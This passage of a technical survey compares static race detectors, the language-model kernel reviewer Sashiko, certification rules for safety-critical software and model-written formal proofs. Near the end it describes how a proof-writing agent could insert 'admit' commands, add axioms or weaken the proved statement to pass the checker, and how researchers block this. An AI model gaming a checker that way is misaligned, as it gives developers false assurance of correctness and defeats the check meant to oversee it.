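| Deadlocks, Linux | 4 | 8 | not counted | 6 |

On the commercial system, the false-alarm share for races was 37%, or 71% if harmless races count as false alarms. On Linux it was 46%, but with only 13 reports the true share could be from about 20% to 75%. These reports came from a ranked list, so the uninspected ones probably had a higher share of false alarms. More than 50 deadlock reports for Linux were still unresolved when the paper came out.

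Many of the false deadlock reports came from code like this:

```c
if (shared)
    pthread_mutex_lock(&m);
count++;
if (shared)
    pthread_mutex_unlock(&m);
```

RacerX doesn't track the value of `shared`, so it also considers a path that takes the lock `m` and never releases it. The thread then seems to hold `m` during everything that follows on that path, so RacerX infers lock orders that can't occur. Engler and Ashcraft removed most such errors by dropping a lock from the lockset wherever no later code releases it.

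They report that judging a single race report can easily take tens of minutes, while judging other errors, such as a forgotten unlock, can take seconds. Linux developers often did not confirm the race reports they received, perhaps because they found them just as hard to judge. A false-alarm share based on confirmed bugs therefore depends partly on how much time people were willing to spend judging each report.

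### What RELAY's filters removed

Voung, Jhala and Lerner (2007), in *RELAY*, tried to miss as few races as possible. Their analyzer summarizes how each function changes the set of locks a thread holds, then combines the summaries. It reached only 5,291 of the kernel's 46,872 functions, because it covered only threads that the kernel itself creates and often couldn't tell where a function pointer leads. Even so, it produced 5,022 warnings. Voung and colleagues drew 90 of them at random and found that 11% were real races. They sorted the false alarms by cause:

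| Cause | What the code does |
| --- | --- |
| Initialization | fills in an object before any other thread can reach it |
| Unlikely aliasing | uses different objects that the pointer analysis can't tell apart |
| Unsharing | takes an object off a shared list, then changes it without a lock |
| Re-entrant locks | takes the same lock twice and releases it once, so the thread still holds it |
| Non-parallel threads | makes one thread wait for another without using a lock |
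| Conditional locking | takes the lock and uses the data only if the same condition holds |

Initialization alone accounted for about 43% of the sample. The false alarm about the buffer in the example program belongs under non-parallel threads.

Voung and colleagues then wrote four simple filters for these patterns, which cut the list from 5,022 warnings to 161. They labeled 31 of the remaining warnings, and 25 were real. Filtering thus lowered the analyzer's false-alarm share on the same kernel from 89% to 19%.

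The filters also removed many real races. One of them, which discards warnings about memory that the pointer analysis can't identify precisely, removed every race in the original sample. In the whole study, Voung and colleagues identified 53 races by hand, and only 25 passed all four filters. If 11% of the 5,022 warnings were real, the full list contained roughly 550 races and the filtered list about 130, so the filters removed about three quarters of them. Voung and colleagues don't consider the loss unacceptable.

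Later static detectors found more bugs, with similarly low reported shares of false alarms. In 2022, a deadlock detector found 54 real deadlocks in Linux 5.10, 31 of which developers confirmed, and 17% of its reports were false alarms. In 2024, a race detector that infers locking rules from statistics, as RacerX did, found 306 real races in Linux and FreeBSD, and 19.9% of its reports were false alarms. These percentages don't account for races that a tool filtered out, as RELAY did, or never considered.

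Researchers are also extending static analysis to bugs like the one on lines 16 and 17 of the example program, where something changes between a check and the use that depends on it. Han, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied Linux patches and found that races are the most common cause of such bugs in the kernel (*Static Detection of TOCTOU Bugs Caused by Kernel Races*).

### Sashiko, a reviewer made of language models

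In March 2026, Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, announced a system that reads kernel patches and comments on them. Google pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the code, which is open source. At launch, Sashiko used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model with instructions based on a set that the kernel developer Chris Mason had written. According to Sashiko's documentation, a review has nine stages:

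1. Identify the purpose of the patch and look for flaws in its design.
2. Compare the code with what the patch's description promises.
3. Trace the execution to find logic errors and unhandled failures.
4. Check how the code manages memory and other resources, including use-after-free bugs.
5. Check locking and synchronization, including deadlocks and thread safety.
6. Look for security flaws, including races between a check and a use.
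7. Check code that controls hardware, including the instructions that stop a processor from reordering memory accesses.
8. Merge duplicates, try to prove or disprove each finding, and estimate its severity.
9. Write the surviving findings up as an email with comments next to the code.

Several stages could find a bug like the freed session in the example program. Stage 8 is meant to reduce false alarms, but like BugLens it uses a model to dismiss reports, so it can also discard real bugs.

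In a test by its developers, Sashiko found 53% of 1,000 recent kernel bugs. They identified the bugs from "Fixes:" tags, which kernel programmers add to a bug fix to name the earlier change that introduced the bug. A couple of months earlier, Sashiko had found just over 30%. Gushchin credits the improvement to better models, instructions and review stages.

Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs in the test, because a bug caught in review never enters the kernel or gets a "Fixes:" tag. This makes it unfair to the reviewers to describe Sashiko as "in some sense" already above the human level, as the documentation does, but the result is still good evidence that Sashiko can add a lot to human review. Gushchin notes that some of the bugs, such as performance problems, are very hard to recognize from the code alone. The project's benchmark program uses a model to judge whether a finding matches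 the known bug, so the score depends somewhat on how strict that model is.

The test doesn't measure false alarms, which Gushchin calls much harder to count. The announcement described Sashiko as rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes too picky. The documentation puts false positives "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and says most of these are in a gray zone. In May 2026, Sashiko's developers reported that about 85% of findings from about 1,500 email threads were true and 10% were false. They put accuracy at almost 97% for findings of critical or high severity.

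### Morton and Stoakes

Two of the kernel's memory-management developers had already drawn very different conclusions from their own experience. In March 2026, Andrew Morton, who decides which memory-management patches go forward, announced that a patch series would have to wait until its author had resolved or convincingly refuted every issue Sashiko reported. Lorenzo Stoakes, one of the people who reviewed most memory-management patches, objected in the email thread *mm/huge_memory* (Stoakes, 2026) that only about half of Sashiko's individual comments were valid and that reviewers were already overworked.

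Morton replied with a count of the emails in which he had pointed authors to a Sashiko review. In 22 cases the author answered that the patch needed changes, in two that it didn't, and in one the answer was unclear. A few more authors wrote that their patch was fine but other code needed fixing, and another 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. Morton considered this a very high hit rate. Stoakes counted ten unanswered emails as misses and got 22 out of 35, or 63%. He added that even this was only the share of reviews with at least one valid comment.

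The distinction matters a great deal. Suppose ten reviews contain three comments each, and exactly one comment in each review is right. Every review was useful, but two thirds of the comments were wrong. More generally, if a review has *k* comments and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

*chance that a review has at least one valid comment* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Sashiko's reviews of memory-management patches contained about 2.3 findings on average, going by a sample of 204. With that number, Morton's count implies the following:

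| How to treat the missing answers | Reviews with a valid comment | Implied share of valid comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| leave out the unclear and unanswered emails | 22 of 24, or 92% | about 66% |
| count them as misses, with 10 unanswered | 22 of 35, or 63% | about 35% |
| count them as misses, with 15 unanswered | 22 of 40, or 55% | about 30% |

Real reviews vary in length, and errors within a review may be related, so the last column is only approximate. But Stoakes's estimate of 50% is well inside that column's range. The two developers' figures are therefore compatible, and they disagree instead about how much wasted reading is acceptable.

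Morton argued that the most important rule is not to add bugs, and that a 50% hit rate easily justifies checking the output. He would welcome merging less code if it had fewer bugs. Stoakes replied that a model can produce comments indefinitely, while the people who judge them can't keep up. He added that new contributors might rewrite good code to satisfy a mistaken comment, and a reviewer would have to tell them to stop. He wanted maintainers to use Sashiko as an aid and look mainly at its most serious findings.

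Gushchin agreed in the same thread that nobody should have to address every issue a model reports, but thought it reasonable to require answers to critical and high-severity findings. Gushchin had earlier warned that fewer false alarms can mean more missed bugs, citing Mason's original instructions as an example. Stoakes had found those instructions, when run with Anthropic's Claude, much less noisy than Sashiko.

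Other developers' impressions also vary. In April, a graphics developer estimated that about half of Sashiko's reports were correct (quoted in Morton, 2026). This matches Stoakes's estimate, but each is one person's impression.

### New findings on every run

Another complaint is that Sashiko raises new points each time it reviews a patch, and it can list objections to a patch that got a clean review the day before. David Hildenbrand, who also reviews memory-management code, finds it particularly annoying when the review of a revised patch contains new mistakes.

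Under a rule like Morton's, even a low error rate adds up over repeated reviews. If a correct patch has a 30% chance of getting at least one false comment each time Sashiko reviews it, its author has an 83% chance of having to refute at least one over five versions. A static analyzer can also give false warnings, but it normally repeats the same ones if the code stays the same, so the author has to dismiss each one only once.

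New findings can also be real bugs that an earlier run missed. In May 2026, a developer posted six fixes for old bugs that Sashiko had found while reviewing an unrelated patch series. Morton replied that the fixes had made Sashiko "point at other stuff". Whether these new reports are a nuisance or a benefit depends on how many are correct.

### What the findings are about

Exelbierd (2026), in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, examined 466 findings to see whether authors were getting comments on bugs they hadn't created. A script sorted the findings by their wording:

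| Subject of the finding | Share |
| --- | --- |
| the patch itself | 72% |
| how the patch interacts with existing code | 12% |
| bugs that were there before | 9% |
| unclassified | 8% |

Old bugs took up little of the average review because about 81% of reviews mentioned none. In the other 19%, they made up 28% of the text on average, so roughly one author in five had to read a substantial amount about someone else's bugs. Exelbierd also checked whether the same findings recurred across different patches and found almost none that did.

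The 9% is probably too low because, as pm215 (2026) points out in *does this undercount "complains about existing problem" ?*, the script counts a bug as old only if Sashiko describes it as one. The count also measures only what a finding is about, not whether it's correct, so a completely mistaken comment about a new line of code would still be in the 72%.

Sashiko's published scores don't separate concurrency bugs from other bugs. The closest available figure is Exelbierd's 12%, because that group includes findings that mention locks or concurrent access. But it also includes findings about how functions call each other, and some concurrency findings may be in other groups. The figure roughly indicates how common concurrency findings are, but doesn't measure how many are wrong.

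The false-alarm share for concurrency could well be higher than Sashiko's average, since races are harder to judge than most bugs. The code patterns that caused false alarms in RELAY, such as removing an object from a shared list before changing it, could also cause them in a model. But a model may recognize some of those patterns from names and comments. Finding out which effect is stronger would require a separate count of false alarms among concurrency reports.

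### Comparing the percentages

The published figures are shares of quite different things:

| Tool and figure | Share of what | False or not shown to be right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RacerX, races in Linux | 13 reports from a ranked list | 46% false, 77% with harmless and unconfirmed |
| RELAY, unfiltered | 90 random warnings on the kernel | 89% |
| RELAY, filtered | 31 of the remaining warnings | 19% |
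| Sashiko, documentation | findings in limited manual checks | under 20% |
| Sashiko, May 2026 | findings in about 1,500 email threads | about 10%, plus 5% neither true nor false |
| Sashiko, Morton | reviews that Morton pointed out to authors | 8% to 45%, depending on missing answers |
| Sashiko, Stoakes | individual comments, from experience | about 50% |

A static detector that scans the whole kernel mostly checks old code, from which users and other tools have already removed many bugs. Sashiko reviews new patches before they are merged. If bugs are more common in new code, a tool that reviews patches will have a lower share of false alarms than an equally good tool that scans the whole kernel.

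Counts based on developers' replies can be biased in a different way, because developers may answer right and wrong comments at different rates. Suppose 60 of 100 comments are right, and developers answer 80% of the right ones but only 20% of the wrong ones, because they don't bother to refute them. They then confirm 48 comments and reject 8, so the tool appears to be right 86% of the time. With these invented numbers, a result like the one from May 2026 would be compatible with a false-alarm share of 40%. The tool can also appear less accurate than it is, if developers fix real bugs without replying and write back only to complain.

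Fix rates such as RacerD's need the same caution. Sashiko's 97% accuracy applies only to the findings that stage 8 rated most serious. It may be an excellent reason to read those first, but it doesn't show how accurate the rest of a review is.

Even the least favorable estimate for Sashiko is far better than Heelan's 2025 result with o3, which was about 50 false alarms for each correct report on the longer input. The tasks differ, since Heelan searched old code for one type of security bug, but newer models and the extra review stages probably explain much of the improvement.

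### The burden on maintainers

For the people who read the reports, the time they spend per real bug matters more than the percentage:

*reading time per real bug* = *time per report* / *precision*

If checking each report takes half an hour, a tool that is right 80% of the time requires about 38 minutes of checking per real bug. That rises to an hour at 50%, about four and a half hours at RELAY's unfiltered 11%, and more than 25 hours at one correct report in 51. Most software teams would gladly spend an hour to prevent a serious kernel bug, but the checking becomes a problem when there are many reports and few people who can judge them.

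Kernel review depends on a small group. Stoakes examined all 3,339 commits, in memory management and elsewhere, that Morton had handled since Linux 6.15, and found that at least one reviewer had approved 2,284 of them. Hildenbrand had approved 21% of these and Stoakes 16%, even though Stoakes had cut back for a couple of months because of burnout and disagreements about review policy.

The Linux kernel's private security list received five to ten reports a day in 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). If each takes half an hour to read, that is roughly 18 to 35 hours of reading a week. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, described the list in May as "almost entirely unmanageable". The number of vulnerabilities fixed per release rose from around 500 to more than 1,500, mostly because of AI tools.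 By September, maintainers were calling themselves "completely overwhelmed", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

These are counts of real vulnerabilities, so fewer false alarms wouldn't remove the burden on maintainers. Most of the bugs have low priority or affect obsolete drivers, but someone still has to read the reports and review the fixes. OpenAI's agents confirmed kernel flaws by triggering them and drafted patches, which saves maintainers from reading the reports but not from reviewing the fixes. Maintainers have deleted some old drivers and the whole ISDN subsystem, which had contained dozens of vulnerabilities.

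In November 2026, Torvalds credited AI-written fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. But that same month, Stoakes stepped down from memory-management duties because of the time lost on poor AI-written patches, Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. The complaint was about patches, but bug reports take up the same reviewers' time. In *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue that review, not writing code, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects.

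The kernel project is unlikely to stop using these tools. In July, after another argument about Sashiko, Torvalds said that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*).

### An audit with one denominator

Researchers could compare Sashiko fairly with a static race detector by running both on the same random sample of patches. They would run the detector on the kernel before and after each patch and count only the new warnings. Both tools' reports would then cover the same changes, with the same base rate of bugs.

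Every comment would need its own verdict, since a verdict on a whole review hides the wrong comments in it. Two developers who know the code could judge each comment independently, without knowing which tool produced it. Besides "right" and "wrong", they would need categories for harmless races, old bugs and cases they can't decide. For a disputed race, a tool that controls thread scheduling could try to force the interleaving. Stoakes has suggested a simpler version for everyday use, a tick or a cross next to each comment on Sashiko's website. A developer asked in March whether there was a way to mark the useful parts of a review, and Gushchin answered that there wasn't yet.

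Assuming a false-alarm share of around 20% for concurrency findings, the audit would need about 250 of them to measure that share separately to within five percentage points. If one Sashiko finding in eight concerns concurrency, that means about 2,000 findings from roughly 870 reviews. At half an hour per finding, each judge would spend about 125 hours on the concurrency findings, which is a lot for a volunteer but little for the companies that depend on the kernel.

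The researchers should also run Sashiko several times on each patch to find out how many of the new comments on later runs are real. They should then follow the patches for a year or two to find bugs that both tools missed and bugs that developers introduced while responding to mistaken comments. iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, points out that a reviewer that catches half of all bugs could still make the code worse if its other comments led developers to add twice as many.

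## What counts as proof for safety-critical code

When a race slips past a tool like RacerD or Sashiko, developers can usually fix it once someone notices, but in some machines the first failure can kill. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. In some of these accidents, the operator had corrected the treatment settings within a few seconds, while another task was still setting up the machine from the old ones. The manufacturer couldn't reproduce the failure at first because it appeared only when someone typed quickly.

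Supporters of sound analysis argue that safety-critical software requires full coverage. Testing alone can't replace that coverage. Aviation regulators expect failures that would cause a crash to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours of testing is e^(−*λT*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion hours, a team would need to test for about 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without a failure.

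The rules for certifying such software are less strict than this argument suggests, but they do give sound tools an advantage.

### What aviation and automotive rules require

DO-178C, a standard from 2011, is the usual basis for certifying aircraft software in the United States and Europe. It assigns software to levels A to E, where an error in level A software could cause the aircraft to crash. At levels A to C, the team has to check the source code for several kinds of error, including data corruption caused by conflicting tasks or interrupts. That covers data races and many atomicity violations. But DO-178C allows people to do this check by reading the code, which can miss races, so it doesn't require the check to find every race.

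A team that wants credit for a mathematical analysis instead follows a supplement, DO-333. Under DO-333, a method counts as formal analysis only if it is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when the property is false. The team must also justify the analysis's assumptions and still run tests on the actual flight computer.

A third document, DO-330, covers tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool does what the team relies on it to do. A tool needs qualification only if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, has a similar rule based on whether the tool could introduce or miss an error and how likely the team is to notice.

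| Use of a race-finding tool | Aviation, DO-330 | Road vehicles, ISO 26262 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An extra search, on top of all required checks | no qualification | usually no qualification |
| The only check for races | level TQL-5, the least demanding | usually TCL3, the class that needs the most evidence |
| A reason to skip other tests or reviews as well | TQL-4 for software levels A and B, otherwise TQL-5 | usually TCL3 |

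For TQL-5, the team specifies what the tool must do in its project and shows that it does. A sound analyzer can meet a useful requirement, such as "report every possible data race in programs that satisfy these assumptions". The method's soundness proof supports the requirement, and tests check that the tool implements the method correctly.

A comparable requirement is hard to write for a language model. A model that misses some races can't satisfy "report every race". It could satisfy "report some races", but that wouldn't justify skipping any other check. A team might try a numerical requirement, such as missing fewer than 1% of races. To be 95% confident of that, the team would have to test the model on about 300 known races of the right kind without a miss. Gong and colleagues' collection from five years of kernel fixes contains only 200 concurrency bugs of all kinds.

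The team would also have to repeat the test for every new version of the model, since results can change greatly from one model to another, as they did for BugLens. Even one version's answers can change from run to run. DO-178B, the standard before DO-178C, allowed teams to qualify only deterministic tools, which always give the same output for the same input.

A model's report that it found no races therefore can't count as evidence that the code is free of them. Any race the model finds is still worth fixing, and a team can use any model as an additional search for races without qualifying it.

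### Astrée and concurrent code

Astrée is the best-known sound analyzer in aviation. Patrick Cousot and colleagues began developing it in Paris in 2001, and the German company AbsInt now sells it. Like Goblint, it uses abstract interpretation. In 2003, it proved that the Airbus A340's main flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, was free of runtime errors such as division by zero or out-of-bounds array access. The analysis took less than an hour and a half.

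That program had no threads. Antoine Miné later extended the method to programs with threads, analyzing one thread at a time, much as Goblint does. Astrée also takes thread priorities into account. If all threads run on one processor core under a fixed-priority scheduler, a low-priority thread can't interrupt a high-priority one unless the high-priority thread has to wait. Astrée can therefore rule out some races in code that uses no locks. It reports possible data races and deadlocks as well as runtime errors.

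Astrée's record looks better than Goblint's two proofs out of 18 open-source programs partly because flight software is easier to analyze. Miné's method was designed for programs with a fixed set of threads, no recursion and no memory allocated while the program runs. Those restrictions exclude several patterns that caused Goblint's false alarms, such as creating threads in a loop and passing each one a pointer into an allocated array. They would also have prevented the use-after-free in the web session example, because there would have been no session to free on line 34.

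The restrictions don't remove all false alarms. An early version of the threaded analysis produced thousands of alarms on an avionics program with 15 threads and more than a million lines of code. The guarantee also depends on the team's description of the system. If the team leaves an interrupt handler off the list of threads, Astrée can't report the races the handler causes.

### A model writes the proof and a checker accepts it

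Few programs are as restricted as flight software. For other programs, a person can often prove properties that an automatic analyzer can't, but such proofs have traditionally taken experts years. In the hybrid approach, a language model writes the proof, and a proof checker, a small trusted program, accepts it only if every step follows. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that the model's hallucinations don't matter, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

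For concurrent code, many such proofs use concurrent separation logic, which tracks the memory each thread owns. The statement *hits* ↦ *n* means that the variable `hits` contains *n* and that the thread holding the statement owns the variable, so no other thread can read or write it.

A lock invariant describes what a lock protects and what must be true of it whenever the lock is free. For `hits_lock` in the example program, it can be as simple as:

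*I* = there is a number *n* such that *hits* ↦ *n*

A thread receives *I* when it takes the lock and has to give it back when it releases the lock. The proof for `serve` then has three steps:

| Line | What the checker verifies | What `serve` owns afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18: takes `hits_lock` | *I* is the invariant of this lock | *hits* ↦ *n* |
| 19: adds one | `serve` owns `hits`, so it may read and write it | *hits* ↦ *n* + 1 |
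| 20: releases `hits_lock` | the new value still satisfies *I* | nothing |

The proof for lines 31 to 33 of `close_session` is the same, and neither proof mentions the other thread. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) explain in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that a general theorem combines such proofs into one that covers every interleaving, because all threads follow the same ownership rules.

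The rules also expose the session bug. When `main` creates the threads, it could give the session to `serve` or `close_session`, but not both. Either line 17 or line 34 then uses memory that its thread doesn't own, so the checker would reject any attempted proof.

A proof would still fail if the programmer took a lock separately for the check, the use and the free, which removes the data race but leaves the atomicity violation. The lock's invariant would be that `sess` is either NULL or a pointer to a valid session. Once `serve` releases the lock after the check on line 16, the proof can no longer assume that `sess` isn't NULL. When `serve` takes the lock again on line 17, the proof can assume only the invariant, which isn't enough to justify using the pointer. The proof therefore covers a kind of bug that race analyzers leave out.

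Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove locks correct in the same way. In a simple lock built from one variable, either the variable is 0 and the lock holds *I*, or it is 1 and some thread holds *I*. An atomic exchange reads the 0 and writes the 1 in one step, so the thread can take *I* in that step. If the programmer splits the exchange into a load and a store, as in the faulty version of `add` that uses `busy`, another thread may take *I* between them, and the proof fails.

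A proof can miss a bug if the statement it proves is too weak. For example, a version of `serve` that set `hits` to 0 would also satisfy *I*. To prove that the program counts both visits, the model could add two variables that exist only in the proof: *a* for the amount `serve` has added to `hits`, and *b* for the amount `close_session` has added. The invariant becomes *hits* ↦ *a* + *b*. When both threads have finished, *a* and *b* are each 1, so `hits` must be 2.

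If the model chooses a bad invariant, it can't complete the proof, so nobody receives a false assurance. ConSynergy lacks this protection, because a wrong constraint from its model can make the solver rule out a real bug. But somebody has to decide in advance exactly what the final statement says. If the model could change "`hits` is 2" to "`hits` is some number", it could prove the weaker statement and still pass the checker.

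### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest demonstration so far is a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started with the libraries' existing fuzz-test programs, which try many generated inputs. They turned each test's expected result into a statement that the program exits normally on all inputs, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

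The project covered 239 such test programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

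Anthropic notes that formal verification has historically required years of expert effort. The operating system kernel seL4, for example, took 20 person-years, though its researchers also had to develop many of their methods first. The library proofs took less effort, but they establish something different. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel behaves as a detailed specification requires, while the library proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. A library that returned the wrong answer for every input could still pass.

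The proofs cover only single-threaded programs, with inputs under 64 MB and a fixed amount of memory. The input limit matters little for most libraries, because few files an attacker would send come close to it. The restriction to single-threaded programs is far more serious for concurrency bugs. If `serve` ran alone, nothing could free the session between lines 16 and 17, so a proof that it never crashes would be correct, but it would give no protection in the real program. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking and faulty hardware among the risks that the work leaves out.

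The original seL4 proof avoided most of the same difficulty because it covered a kernel that ran on a single processor core with interrupts mostly off, which left few interleavings to consider.

### Model-written proofs for concurrent code

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel from MIT, including all its concurrency. The kernel runs on several cores, uses many separate locks, and allows interrupts while its own code is running. The proof covers the compiled kernel instruction by instruction, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. It took 102 days, including building the framework, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

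xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which makes it close to seL4 in size. If the paper's two authors did all of the human work, the proof took less than 0.6 person-years. They designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. Both are leading researchers in operating systems, so an ordinary development team would probably need longer.

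The xv6 theorem doesn't rule out deadlocks, because it describes what the system may do but never requires the system to do anything. A kernel in which two threads wait forever for each other's locks produces no wrong output, so it satisfies the theorem. The example program's deadlock between `lock_a` and `lock_b` would also pass this kind of proof, even though a lock-order graph reveals it immediately.

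Other experiments measure how often models can prove statements that people have already written. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the existing proofs from Iris, a widely used version of concurrent separation logic, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write new ones. They did the same for proofs about Rust's standard library, including its `Mutex` and `RwLock` types. After a failed attempt, the agent received the error message and the part still to prove, and could try up to 30 more times.

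In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on Verus, a tool that adds specifications and proofs to Rust. They removed the parts of a proof that connect an atomic operation to a protocol's rules, or the parts that show each step preserves the protocol's invariants. The agents had 20 minutes to restore the proof without changing the code or its specification. *KVerus* (2026) describes a system that looks up related definitions and lemmas elsewhere in a project before writing a Verus proof.

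| Experiment | Task | Proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kan and colleagues, Iris | 4,257 lemmas about the logic itself | all |
| Kan and colleagues, Rust library | 217 lemmas | all |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, single gaps | 75 tasks | 75–85% |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, whole modules | 17 tasks | 29–47% |
| *KVerus* | functions in large Rust projects, not all concurrent | 51% |

The differences partly reflect how much time the agents had. The hardest Iris lemma took 4.7 hours, while Ribeiro and colleagues allowed only 20 minutes. Their main tests also used GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort, although stronger models were available. The agents left seven single gaps, all involving atomic operations, and seven modules unsolved. In a follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved five of those gaps but only one of the modules.

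Memorization could have helped in both studies, since the original proofs are public. Kan and colleagues found that Claude's proofs differed from the published ones, except in trivial cases. Claude also proved all 72 lemmas from three files that nobody had yet translated into Lean, another proof language. Proofs of the same mathematics existed in Rocq, but Claude still had to construct them in Lean.

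A model that proves every existing lemma may still be unable to verify a new program on its own, because people had already chosen the definitions, the invariants and the order of the lemmas, which is often the hardest part. The xv6 project is stronger evidence because it started from ordinary code written without verification in mind.

The method has also begun to help maintainers. *KVerus* reports proofs for 23 previously unverified functions in CortenMM, the memory manager of an operating system written in Rust.

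### Proving that a bug is real

A model can also prove that a program has a bug. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) presents a logic in which a model has to attach a checked proof to each bug report. The proof follows one interleaving step by step until the failure occurs. For the session bug, it would follow `close_session` to line 33, then follow `serve` past the check on line 16, and then show that the accesses on lines 17 and 34 conflict and that nothing orders them. Mizzle handles OCaml programs, not C programs.

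Unlike a test, this works no matter how rarely the interleaving occurs. In one of the paper's examples, two threads push values onto a stack, and one push can overwrite the other. On an ordinary computer, the failure often took more than a thousand runs to appear. The researchers planted bugs in code, and a model could prove them for less than a dollar each on average. It also found and proved two previously unknown bugs in Saturn, an OCaml library of concurrent data structures.

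Moine and colleagues prove that their logic never certifies a false alarm and that every real bug in their model of OCaml has a proof. This would spare a maintainer who receives hundreds of reports most of the reading. It doesn't help a team that needs to know whether any races remain, because a language model that finds no proof may have overlooked a bug.

### Weak memory models

Moine and colleagues assume sequential consistency, as most static analyzers do, but reads on real processors can return older values. A weak memory model specifies which older values a read can return, and a proof that ignores them may not hold on the actual machine.

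In the model that Kaashoek and Zeldovich use for xv6, memory is a log of all writes. Each core has a timestamp, which marks the oldest position in the log that it may still read from. Suppose the programmer of the example had used C's relaxed setting for `ready`, which doesn't order other accesses. Leaving out unrelated writes, the log after line 22 is:

| Position | Write |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | the starting values: `buffer[0]` is 0 and `ready` is 0 |
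| 1 | `buffer[0]` = 42 |
| 2 | `ready` = 1 |

If the core that runs `close_session` still has timestamp 0, the following can happen:

1. On line 36, it reads `ready` as of position 2 and gets 1.
2. On line 37, it reads `buffer[0]` as of position 0 and prints 0 instead of 42.

A fence, an instruction that orders memory accesses, prevents this. A fence between the two reads moves the core's timestamp up to 2, so the second read has to return 42. The compiler adds a suitable fence under C's default setting. A proof that assumes sequential consistency can't distinguish the safe program from the faulty one, but a proof in the xv6 model has to show that the fence is there.

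The xv6 model still doesn't allow everything the RISC-V specification does. It keeps each core's writes in order, but some RISC-V processors may reorder them, so the theorem doesn't apply to those processors. Ribeiro and colleagues leave weak memory to future work. The published success rates therefore give little evidence of how well language models handle the low-level synchronization code where weak memory matters most.

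### What a checked proof leaves open

Proof languages usually have commands, such as `admit`, that let people temporarily assume a step without proving it. An agent could use one to make an error disappear. Kan and colleagues therefore block any edit that contains such a command or adds an axiom, and they check that the agent hasn't dropped or altered a lemma. Ribeiro and colleagues use a separate program to detect changes to the code or its specification. Such checks have to be as reliable as the proof checker, because the proof checker would accept a valid proof of an altered statement.

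A harder problem is a specification that doesn't match what people meant. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how the head of Claude Code asked a model to formalize one of Anthropic's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and races. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't settle whether the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

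In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote proofs for parts of liblzma, a data-compression library, but only people could approve changes to the specifications. Verification also revealed a case of undefined behavior in the original C code.

The software and hardware that a proof relies on can also be wrong. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow. The program and its proof were written in Lean, and the bug was in Lean's runtime, which the proof relied on but did not cover. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided some of this risk by verifying the compiled kernel, but they still had to trust a model of the processor. They found a bug in the official RISC-V model during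 the project, and others may remain.

The label "verified" can also hide how much of a product the proof covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formal verification. Cryspen replied with an essay on the method's strengths and limits, and the two companies remain in dispute. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but points out that people use the term to mean many different things.

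Even with these gaps, a checked proof is stronger evidence than a language model's output. Each gap concerns an assumption that someone can write down and examine, whereas a language model's "no race found" comes with no list of assumptions. Many proofs can also share one specification or hardware model.

### How regulators treat AI-based tools

Recent guidance on AI in aviation and cars is mostly about AI inside the product. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning and the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap focus on AI in aviation systems and operations. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. None of them allows credit for a language model's finding that source code is free of races, so a team that wants such credit still has to satisfy the ordinary rules for tools.

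Those rules favor the hybrid approach. DO-330 requires qualification only when nobody verifies a tool's output, and a proof checker verifies everything the model writes. The team would have to qualify the checker and any program that translates code into logic, but not the model. There is a precedent for giving credit to proofs. Airbus used them in place of some unit tests for the A380's software, long before language models could write them.

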